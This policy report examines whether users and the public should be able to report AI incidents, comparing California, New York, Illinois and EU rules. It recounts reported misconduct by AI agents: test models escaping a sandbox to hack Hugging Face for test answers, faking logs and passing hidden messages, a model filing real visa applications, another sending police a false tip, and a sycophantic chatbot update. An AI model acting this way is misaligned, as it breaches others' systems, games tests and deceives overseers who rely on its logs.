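# Should users and the public be able to report AI incidents?

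## Who can report AI incidents under current law

AI incident reporting means collecting accounts of AI incidents, events in which an AI system causes harm or behaves dangerously, so that people outside the company concerned can investigate, warn others or change the rules. An event that could have caused harm but did not is a near miss. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have laws that require some companies to report some incidents. Lawmakers have found it harder to decide what to do about everyone else, since users, victims and outside researchers sometimes see an incident before the developer understands it.

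That happened in July 2026. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for public download, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face's staff had detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. OpenAI made that connection on 20 July and published it the next day, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It had been testing several models for hacking ability, with their usual safeguards reduced. Without being told to, the models escaped their isolated test environment and went into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called this "an unprecedented cyber incident".

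California law already required AI developers to report dangerous incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). But Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. So the public's information about the breach at that point came from a victim and a developer who had chosen to talk.

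### Four choices in any reporting system

Lawmakers who set up a reporting system have to decide which events count, what a report must contain, who must or may send one, and who receives it.

A legislature can limit reporting to events that cause injury or damage, or it can also include near misses and warning signs. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, prefer the broader option because officials who hear only about mass deaths or huge losses learn little they wouldn't otherwise know.

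A report can be anything from a date and a few lines to a full technical account. A short summary of the Hugging Face breach would leave out what Arnold and Llerena say an outsider would need to judge it, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long the activity went on before anyone at OpenAI noticed, and whether the company had seen anything similar before.

AI incident reporting systems fall into three broad types, based on who can report. Developer-only systems accept reports only from the companies that build the models. Public systems also accept them from users, victims, researchers or anyone else. Hybrid systems require developers to report and let others do so voluntarily. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy recommended a hybrid system in June 2025.

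Reports might go to an emergency office, a financial regulator, an attorney general or a specialist AI body. Arnold and Llerena worry that if reports stay inside a state agency with little authority, society will bear the burden of reporting and get little of the benefit.

Letting anyone report AI incidents does not help much if the law covers only events that outsiders cannot recognise, or if nobody has to read the reports. California's law has both problems to some extent.

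### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The act requires frontier developers to report incidents. A frontier developer is anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue are "large" frontier developers and have further duties.

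What they must report is a critical safety incident. The full text, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four categories:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
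3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must take one of three forms: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading the control of its developer or user.

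The first three categories all require actual harm. Stealing the weights of the world's most capable model would not be a critical safety incident if nobody was hurt. If a model escaped its developer's control and wrecked another company's data without hurting anyone, that would not count either unless the losses passed a billion dollars. Only the deception category covers events that have harmed no one, and only when several conditions all hold.

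A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours.

The law also opens the channel to "a member of the public", a term it does not define. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a portal where the public and developers alike can file confidentially. A report, whoever sends it, contains four items:

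- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short, plain description
- whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a frontier model

A developer can easily provide this information, but anyone else would struggle with the second and fourth items. On 16 July, Hugging Face could have given Cal OES a date and a good description, but it could hardly have explained how an unidentified model had deceived an unidentified developer, or whether that developer had been using the model internally. An injured person would have an easier time with the categories that involve bodily harm, but would still have to show a link to a frontier model and to a theft of weights, a loss of control or a catastrophe. A user who received dangerous medical advice from a chatbot would normally have no such link to report.

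Cal OES "shall review" reports from developers but "may review" reports from members of the public, so it can lawfully leave a public report unread. Nothing in the section requires officials to acknowledge a report or tell the sender what became of it. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, California is deciding how to sort incoming incident information now, as it begins to implement the law.

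Reports from either side stay out of public view because they are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES or the attorney general may pass them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after weighing trade secrets and security. The Legislature and governor will routinely receive only an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* in the state's register of agency reports. The summary covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, so a report from the public that the agency has not reviewed need not be counted. CalMatters pointed out shortly before the law took effect that readers will not learn which models were involved, because the summary is anonymised.

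Employees have a separate route under SB 53, which protects those who raise concerns if their work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents. The attorney general must publish a yearly summary of their reports too.

### Did the breach meet the definition?

No one has suggested that the Hugging Face breach killed or injured anybody or cost a billion dollars, which leaves the deception category. In July, Arnold and Llerena concluded that the breach might meet some of that category's conditions, but that it was far from clear it met them all. Evidence from August changes part of their analysis.

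One requirement is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer. In July, it was doubtful that the incident met this requirement. The models had cheated on a test, but the public did not know whether they had tried to hide it, and one could read the episode as software using every available means to finish a task. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an outside investigation. According to Mission Local's summary, it found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is a very clear case of deceiving the people who rely on it. Sixteen days before those findings came out, Snow had told legislators that the threshold was not met.

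The deception must also have served to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The models did get around OpenAI's controls, but much of that was ordinary hacking, and exploiting a software flaw is not obviously deception. The faked logs fit this requirement better, because developers monitor their models partly through logs.

KQED overstated the exception for evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior" when it wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking inside a closed environment, and Arnold and Llerena saw no sign that anyone had designed it to produce an attack on a real company. OpenAI also reported in August that agents had begun communicating through unauthorised channels in May, during training runs before the evaluation at issue, which further weakens the case for applying the exception.

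The last condition, that the behaviour "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena thought that an incident with limited financial damage and no injuries was far from the mass casualties in the definition, and noted that most improvements in capability raise the potential consequences somewhat. On the other hand, the incident fits two of the three forms of catastrophe in the statute, an unsupervised cyberattack and a model evading its developer's control. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot", evidence that capable agents can take dangerous actions that no human directed. But someone would still have to argue that the break-in pointed to a foreseeable risk of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in losses, and a company's lawyers could in good faith decline to make that argument.

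On the August evidence, the breach probably meets the conditions about deception and evaluation, so whether it must be reported depends on a judgment about future risk. The developer makes that judgment first because it holds the facts. Arnold and Llerena object that this order is backwards, because officials need a report to work out whether an incident points to greater danger, but the law makes that danger a condition of the report.

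Cal OES has stood by its reading of SB 53, and a spokesperson told Mission Local that the law leaves some cybersecurity incidents at AI companies outside the reporting duty by design. Companies have since disclosed more cases, including at Anthropic and Meta, in which models got into outside organisations' systems. Mission Local found that SB 53 did not cover those either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Newsom has asked state agencies how to bring loss-of-control incidents into the reporting duty (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). Expanded incident reporting is also among the recommendations in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), but the definition above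 is still in force.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires the state to set up an incident-reporting mechanism for use by "a frontier developer or a member of the public", according to New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The first version, which the legislature passed in June 2025, required large developers to report safety incidents but created no channel for anyone else. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* recounts that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would revise it, objecting that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The revision, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the earlier text with one modelled closely on California's law.

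| | New York, June 2025 | New York, as amended | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Usual deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Recipient | Attorney general and state homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Cal OES |
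| Public channel | No | Yes; review optional | Yes; review optional |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |
| In force | Replaced before taking effect | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2026 |

The amendment that gave New Yorkers the right to report also narrowed the definition of a "safety incident", removing most events that had not yet caused harm. The June 2025 text included a frontier model acting autonomously without a user's request, the theft or escape of model weights, and the critical failure of technical controls. None of these had to injure anyone, but each had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. The amended Act instead uses California's four categories word for word. The Hugging Face breach would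 have fitted the earlier list much better, though whether it showed an increased risk of critical harm would still have been open to argument.

New York's 72-hour deadline is stricter than a simple comparison with California's suggests, because the clock can start before a developer has determined that an incident occurred. It starts either at that determination or when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The second trigger could matter in a case like OpenAI's. By the company's account, one internal team saw unauthorised agent activity in late May, and the leaders handling a related security incident in July did not know the significance of that activity.

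New York's Department of Financial Services can also make rules under the Act, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that these may include additional reporting requirements. Cal OES has no comparable general power. But New York's Act lacks the whistleblower protections in SB 53.

Illinois followed with Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, though many of its duties begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois Senate Democrats say the state emergency management agency is to set up a way for both developers and members of the public to report incidents, with a 72-hour deadline for developers. Arnold and Llerena found that Illinois defines a critical safety incident exactly as the other two states do.

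### The EU AI Act

European law defines incidents much more broadly. Under the AI Act, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death qualifies, and a single unlawfully discriminatory hiring decision could too.

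Under the EU AI Act, the duty to report rests on companies and other organisations. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select staff or banks use to assess borrowers. The provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the national product-safety regulator) of the country where it happened. The deadline is normally 15 days, but it is 10 days if someone has died and two if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. An organisation that uses such a system in its work and identifies a serious incident must inform the provider first and then the authority. Article 55 covers the largest general-purpose models. The Act presumes that this group includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Providers of these models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

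Article 85 lets any person or organisation complain to a market surveillance authority if they have grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act. A complaint alleges that a company broke a rule, whereas an incident report describes something that happened, whether or not anyone was at fault. A patient could be harmed by a system that met every legal requirement, which would leave no infringement to complain about. A company can also infringe the Act without causing an incident, for example by never carrying out a required risk assessment. Authorities must take complaints into account in their surveillance work, a guarantee that members of the public in California do not have.

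The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document from July 2025 that companies can sign to show compliance, goes a little further towards public reporting. Signatories with the largest models agree to look for serious incidents in sources such as news coverage, research papers and incident databases. They also agree to help users and other third parties report incidents to the company, or to the AI Office and national authorities, by telling them about direct reporting channels where these exist. The code does not create a reporting channel at the AI Office.

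The Act's duties take effect in stages. Those on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In spring 2026, both the European Parliament and the member states backed new dates of December 2027 for most of these systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. On that timetable, Article 73 will apply to few systems for another year. Until the high-risk rules apply, someone complaining about a hiring tool can rely mainly on the Act's outright bans and its transparency rules.

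## The case for taking reports from users and the public

The best-known argument for hybrid reporting comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Governor Newsom had asked three research leaders in September 2024 for advice on governing advanced AI, and the group they assembled recommended mandatory reports of adverse events (the medical term for incidents) from developers and voluntary ones from users. The group reasoned that even a perfectly designed safety policy cannot prevent every bad outcome, so governments need some way to learn what AI systems do once people are using them.

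Supporters expect four benefits from a reporting system. It can reveal harms that nobody thought to look for, because a regulator can ask about any event that damages life, property or finances without first listing the ways AI might cause it. It can prevent expensive accidents by exposing weaknesses that several companies' products share. It gives government and industry a common set of facts and a standard way to exchange them. It also costs less than most regulation, because companies fill in forms only when something goes wrong and the agency waits for reports instead of inspecting everyone.

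The list builds on a recommendation that the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a panel that advised the US president, made in November 2023 (NAIAC document archive, 2025). Some of the same people wrote both documents, so they are better read as one argument than as independent endorsements.

Bommasani and colleagues also describe three difficulties. Officials have to define a reportable event broadly enough to include unexpected incidents but narrowly enough that they can make sense of the reports. Reading and investigating the reports can also be expensive. Handling mandatory cyber-incident reports at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, is estimated to cost billions of dollars over ten years. The group thinks the benefits probably far exceed that sum, but a cost that large is hard to reconcile with the claim that reporting is cheap for government. The third difficulty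 is underreporting, which occurs even where the law requires reports, as with reactions to vaccines. They expect reporting to work best when companies and regulators both want to remove the risk, or when the law protects people who report.

Two parts of their advice favour a more limited system than letting everyone report everything. They want to begin with a tightly defined set of harms, because systems in other fields that accepted too much have sometimes buried useful reports under useless ones. They also say that governments must weigh the reliability of reports against the cost of processing them.

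Starting with a short list of reportable harms conflicts with the first benefit, because the list will leave out harms nobody anticipated. The proposed remedy is for the agency to review the reports it receives and revise the list, possibly with the power to widen it. California's legislature adopted a short list but did not include the power to widen it.

Most of this reasoning would support developer-only reporting almost as well. Bommasani and colleagues explain only briefly why users should be included. Their main reason is that a mix of mandatory and voluntary reports produces the most evidence. Other proposals argue in more detail for taking reports from outsiders.

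### Who would report what, and to whom

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) suggest starting with mandatory reports only for severe, narrowly defined events, while accepting voluntary reports of less serious harms. A user who got dangerous medical advice from a chatbot could then report it, which SB 53's narrow definition of an incident normally prevents. Three of the four authors also worked on the California report.

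In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Dixon and Frase (2024) propose a separate, easily accessible reporting channel for the public, journalists and watchdog groups. Reports would go to a body independent of the company involved, not just to a chatbot's customer service. They also want an independent agency to investigate significant incidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for US transport accidents. That would make public reporting more practical, because people could describe what happened and leave investigators to find out why.

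In 2025, CSET listed what a mandatory report should contain: the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, who was affected and the circumstances. It offers the same list as a template for reports from the public. Most users could supply everything except the technical data. Cal OES instead asks them to explain why an event meets the legal definition.

Outside researchers can often find a weakness in a model before it hurts anyone, but companies' terms of service often prohibit this research, so a researcher who reports a flaw risks a ban or even a lawsuit. Bommasani and colleagues write that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for a safe harbour, a legal protection like the one cybersecurity testers have. They add that flaw disclosures need to reach more than one company. A trick that defeats one model's safeguards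 often works on others, so a report to only one developer can leave the rest exposed.

Longpre and co-authors developed the idea of third-party flaw disclosure in 2025. Their paper reviews the law, classifies the existing ways to disclose flaws and gives a sample workflow for reporting one, according to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026).

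Dai and colleagues think flaw disclosure is a good start but that it usually treats each report as a separate bug to fix. They propose letting anyone affected by a particular AI system report a bad experience with it. The reports would go to an organiser, which could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body such as a government agency or charity. The organiser would combine the reports over time and act when they pointed to a fault in the AI system. Dai and colleagues know of no public system of this kind for AI in mainstream use.

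In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) summarise their memo on New York's RAISE Act, published through Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab. They want reports from the whole supply chain, meaning the businesses that train, host, adapt and deploy models. They believe the Act gives some of these businesses a reason to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports cheaper to file and setting strong standards on conflicts of interest.

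The British proposal gives the public a smaller role. In *AI incident reporting*, a paper for the non-profit Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Shaffer Shane notes that news outlets have recorded over 10,000 AI safety incidents since 2014. He wants ministers to learn about new harms through a proper system rather than from the press. Government bodies would report failures in their own use of AI. The technology department (DSIT) would ask regulators where the worst gaps are, then build the capacity to monitor and investigate incidents, perhaps with a pilot database. Yet a user or relative would probably notice some of the harms he worries about, such as a chatbot companion encouraging suicide, before any regulator did.

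The UK still has no mandatory system for reporting AI incidents. In October 2026 the government said it would look at how serious AI incidents and near misses could be identified and reported, as part of its work on a cybersecurity bill (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). It has not yet settled the details. The following month, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the absence of mandatory incident reporting among ten critical gaps in the country's AI safety framework.

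| Proposal | Who reports | What they report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and colleagues | Developers must; users may | A narrow set of harms at first | A government agency, which shares reports with specialist regulators |
| Gailmard and colleagues | Some must; others may | Severe events if mandatory, lesser harms if voluntary | Government |
| Dixon and Frase | Companies with a legal duty must; anyone else may | Incidents in any sector | An independent body |
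| Third-party flaw disclosure | Outside researchers | Weaknesses, whether or not they have caused harm | The developer and others whose systems may share the flaw |
| Dai and colleagues | Anyone affected by a particular system | Bad experiences with it | The developer, a customer or an outside body |
| Matias and Zhang | Businesses across the supply chain | Incidents involving open-weight models and agents, among others | New York State |
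| Shaffer Shane | Government bodies and regulators | Failures in public services, then other urgent gaps | DSIT |

Three arguments run through these proposals. They are easy to confuse, but they rest on different assumptions and support different kinds of reporting.

### Outsiders see harms that developers cannot

In the third week of April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained online that it was encouraging people to stop taking their medication and agreeing with conspiracy theories. OpenAI withdrew the update by 29 April. Dai and colleagues use this as their main example of what users can contribute. OpenAI had not identified the problem before release and noticed it because so many people posted about it.

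Pre-release testing has general limits too. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief by three of the people behind the tiered proposal, points out that the most serious risks often emerge only after release, when people use models in complicated settings. Users also know things that testers don't. An accountant may spot a plausible but wrong calculation, and someone from a particular culture may recognise an insult that a developer's staff would miss.

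The argument is stronger for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. These models can run on people's own computers, and the developer may never learn what people did with them. Matias and Zhang recount that in June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If criminals released a worm like that, the model's developer would have no usage logs to check, and investigators would have to start with the victims.

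The case for user reports is weaker for models that run on the developer's own servers. Anthropic's Clio system, for instance, groups Claude conversations by topic to find uses the company had not anticipated. A developer with a tool like that can look for problems in far more conversations than users will report. But the developer still can't see what happens after a conversation ends, such as whether someone who was told to stop taking their medication did so.

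Users and the public can provide new information about harms that the developer's records don't cover, but only if they realise that AI was involved. The owner of an infected computer may not know that a language model was directing the worm, and a rejected loan applicant may not know that an algorithm made the decision.

### Developers have reasons to stay silent

Even when a developer knows about an incident, it may prefer not to disclose it. Arnold and Llerena, in their commentary for LawAI, say companies might be reluctant to disclose serious events without a legal duty. Fear of lawsuits is one possible reason. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* quotes Thierer, a critic of broad reporting requirements, as saying that incident reports could lead to litigation. Jeanmarie, of the Future Society, replied that a well-designed system would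 reduce that risk, because a company that learned from reported incidents could show a court that it had acted reasonably. If she is right and developers' lawyers agree, developers have less reason to stay silent.

Developers have a mixed recent record of disclosing incidents. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* says the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, companies that AI agents had breached, government evaluators and AI firms themselves. In one case, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that Anthropic itself reported this to the government and disclosed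 it publicly in October. Developers sometimes volunteer embarrassing facts, but nobody can count the incidents they have kept to themselves.

If developers' silence were the only problem, lawmakers could require them to report incidents and fine those that don't. Public reporting helps only if someone outside management knows what the company is withholding and is free to disclose it. When a model misbehaves inside a company, that person is usually an employee, who needs protection from retaliation more than a public web form. In *Message Incoming*, a proposal for a voluntary national reporting hub in the US, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) ask where such a whistleblower would go today.

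When a model gets into someone else's systems, the victim may know enough to report it, as Hugging Face did in July. Reports from ordinary users matter mainly when a company has received many complaints about a fault and has said nothing. Each user knows only about their own case, but an independent agency that received all their reports could see that the problem was widespread.

### Many weak reports can reveal a pattern

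One person's bad experience with an AI system may be a fluke or a misunderstanding, but Dai and colleagues argue that many similar reports about the same system are much more informative. They imagine a charity collecting reports from people who applied to one bank for loans. No single applicant could show that the bank's algorithm discriminated, but the reports together might suggest that it rejected Black applicants with healthy finances at a higher rate. In a hospital, doctors' reports about software that writes up appointments might reveal that it tends to make mistakes when a patient has to take medication on a schedule.

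People already report some AI problems on social media, as they did with the GPT-4o update, but social media favours problems that make funny or alarming posts. The GPT-4o fault was easy to illustrate and seemed to affect everyone. An error that affects only people with a rare disease could persist for months without attracting attention.

Dai and colleagues also describe an analysis of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using it for therapy, companionship or emotional support appeared to grow substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and someone watching the forum could have spotted the change almost as it happened. But no one could tell from the posts how common such use was, or whether the new model had caused the increase.

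Any reporting system would face the same limit unless the agency also knew how many people used the product. A thousand complaints would be alarming for a tool with 10,000 users, but might mean little for one with a billion. Reports also have to name the system involved and describe events in a comparable way, which standard lists like CSET's are meant to ensure. Someone then has to review the reports together and be able to act on the findings. Gailmard and colleagues note that US regulators responsible for medicines, consumer protection and road safety already have recall or enforcement powers that cover unsafe AI products, so a report could lead to action without a new AI regulator.

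The argument that public reports can reveal patterns depends on collecting many reports of fairly common harms. But the state laws provide for public reports only of critical safety incidents, which should be very rare.

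## The case for relying on developers' reports

If an agency took reports only from the companies that build AI models, those companies would have more control over what officials learn. OpenAI, Anthropic and several trade groups wrote to California's leaders about frontier AI rules in 2025, but none of their published letters argues against letting the public report. People who say the industry opposes public reporting are inferring it from what companies have said about federal rules and narrow definitions.

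### What companies have said

In August 2025, while the legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer sent Governor Newsom a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). Lehane asked California to treat developers as complying with its rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He argued that national bodies could run tests that a state could not, because the tests need security expertise and access to sensitive information. He did not mention incident reports, so his letter leaves open who may send them. If California had agreed, developers would presumably have sent theirs to Brussels or Washington.

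Anthropic supported California's SB 53 in a letter that appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September. Anthropic listed the duty to report critical safety incidents among the bill's main features, and warned that without the law, competition could push labs to cut back their own safety and disclosure programmes. This competitive pressure is a good reason to make developers' reports mandatory, because a company that admits its failures may otherwise lose business to one that keeps quiet. Anthropic did not discuss reports from the public, but the bill also included a channel for them.

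The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, comes closest to stating a preference for relying on developers' reports. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes incident reporting as typically running from industry to an authority, and never mentions users as possible reporters. The Forum wants the companies that will have to report to help write the definitions. It would leave near misses to voluntary sharing between companies, researchers and governments. It presented the same position at a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, in slides of the same title (2026). The Forum does not say that only developers should report, but an agency that followed its advice closely would probably end up with a developer-only system.

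By August 2026, OpenAI had asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to watch those models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That would cover the Hugging Face breach, but probably not the visa applications that Anthropic's model filed, because it didn't have to break into anything to file them. The Next Web reports nothing in the request about who should be able to report incidents. It says OpenAI has backed the New York and Illinois laws. Both laws let the public report incidents.

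### How legislators narrowed SB 53

The trade groups objected to other parts of the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. In their first letter, excerpted in the same committee's July analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), they called it "infeasible" to make a developer report incidents in products that other businesses had built on its models, since the developer does not control those products. They also thought 15 days might be too short to establish the facts. Another trade group, Chamber of Progress, called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and said it covered hypothetical scenarios.

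Legislators responded by cutting down the list of reportable events. The committee's September analysis says they did so to address opponents' concerns.

| Event | July 2025 version, with committee amendments | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals or tampers with model weights | Reportable | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| A developer loses control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or property damage | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury |
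| A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to elicit this | Reportable | Reportable only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| A model crosses one of the developer's own danger thresholds for the first time | Reportable | Not reportable |

The Hugging Face breach would probably have been reportable under the July text. That text did not yet include the condition of materially increased catastrophic risk, which is the one the breach is least likely to meet.

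These changes did not affect the public channel or the rule that officials may ignore reports made through it. But the public can report only what the law defines as an incident, so each cut to the developers' duty also reduced what everyone else could report. Someone who found stolen model weights for sale online could have filed a valid report under the July version, but under the final law they could do so only after somebody got hurt.

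### The arguments and the best replies

Developers hold most of the evidence. A company can look up the instructions it gave a model, the commands the model ran and the logs of what followed, while an outsider usually sees only the result. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had broken in, but it took OpenAI to explain that the agent was looking for the answers to a test. An agency that wants to know why a model misbehaved will eventually have to ask the developer.

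However, a developer can hold evidence of an incident for months without noticing it. In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer recounts that Anthropic did not detect this until late September and told the police in early October. Many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments may have happened that summer, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). If they are right, developers have missed most of these escapes.

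Companies that do know about an incident may still delay reporting it. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, which it did by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised to Australia and said it should have shared early findings instead of finishing its own investigation first. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

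The trade groups' complaint about other businesses' products also counts against developer-only reporting, because if developers cannot report what happens in products they do not control, someone else has to.

Unchecked reports could also overwhelm an agency and, if it published them, mislead people about which products are dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum warns that overly broad definitions of an incident produce so many reports that officials miss the ones they need to act on. Its warning was about definitions, but accepting reports from every user would also increase the number of reports. California's review of public reports is optional, which saves the agency time, and confidentiality prevents the state from spreading unchecked accusations. But because review is optional, an important report may go unread.

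A reporting channel open to the public could attract people with something to gain. A company could report a rival's product, and someone planning a lawsuit could file a report to get their complaint on an official record. An agency can limit the damage by asking for evidence and treating each report as a lead to check. Excluding the public would not remove the legal risk, because a developer's own report is likely to be much more useful in court. Hoefer notes that a candid one may describe what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time. Fear of lawsuits is therefore a bigger problem for developers' reports than for the public's, and it may lead companies to write vaguer ones.

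Reports can also contain details that help attackers or competitors. The trade groups compared publishing a developer's security practices to a bank putting the locations of its cameras online. They were talking about the safety plans that SB 53 makes companies publish, but a full account of how a model escaped could be just as useful to an attacker. In September they added that Cal OES would need strong security to protect the risk assessments it receives from criminals and foreign governments. Most users do not know any company secrets, so their reports pose little danger of this kind. Outside researchers' reports can pose more, because a description of a working jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) can serve as instructions. The usual precaution is to warn those who can fix a weakness before telling anyone else. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy recommends this, and the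 trade groups quoted its recommendation.

Only the argument about evidence is a reason to prefer developers as reporters. The other concerns are reasons to handle reports carefully, whoever sends them.

### Catastrophes and everyday harms

Developers have the best evidence about what a model does during training, while users and their families have the best evidence about what happens after a conversation ends. A legislature's choice of which incidents to cover therefore largely determines who submits the reports, although *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists the two as separate design choices.

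Developer-only reporting makes most sense where the aim is to prevent catastrophes. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) groups frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research as sectors that pose extreme risks to national security. A public web form would add little to the system it proposes, in which AI providers must notify a government agency within 24 hours of an incident and the agency has powers to investigate.

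The trade groups wanted SB 53 to focus on risks that are new to advanced AI, since people could already use ordinary software to commit fraud or attack infrastructure. The California Report also advised starting with a narrow set of harms. But a system with a very high threshold may receive almost no reports. At the end of November 2026, Fischer and Presta wrote that no breakout by an AI agent had clearly met the definition that California, New York and Illinois share. Officials who never receive a report get no practice handling one and learn nothing about the harms people are already experiencing.

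In an invented example, a mother in Fresno finds that a frontier developer's chatbot has encouraged her 15-year-old son to harm himself. He told her before he did anything, and she wants someone to look into it.

She could start with the company. SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a way for people to contact them, and the company could find the conversation, work out what went wrong and fix it. But it would have to tell Cal OES only about a critical safety incident, and this is not one, so her report would go no further unless the company chose to pass it on.

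She could also use the Cal OES portal, where she would have to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. Nobody stole the model's weights, the model did not deceive its developer, and the event did not put 50 people at risk. If her son had been injured, she could try to argue that there was a "loss of control" of the model, a term that the law does not define. That argument would be weak for a harmful answer in an ordinary conversation. Even if Cal OES chose to read her report, SB 53 would not require the agency to send it to an office that deals with children or consumer products.

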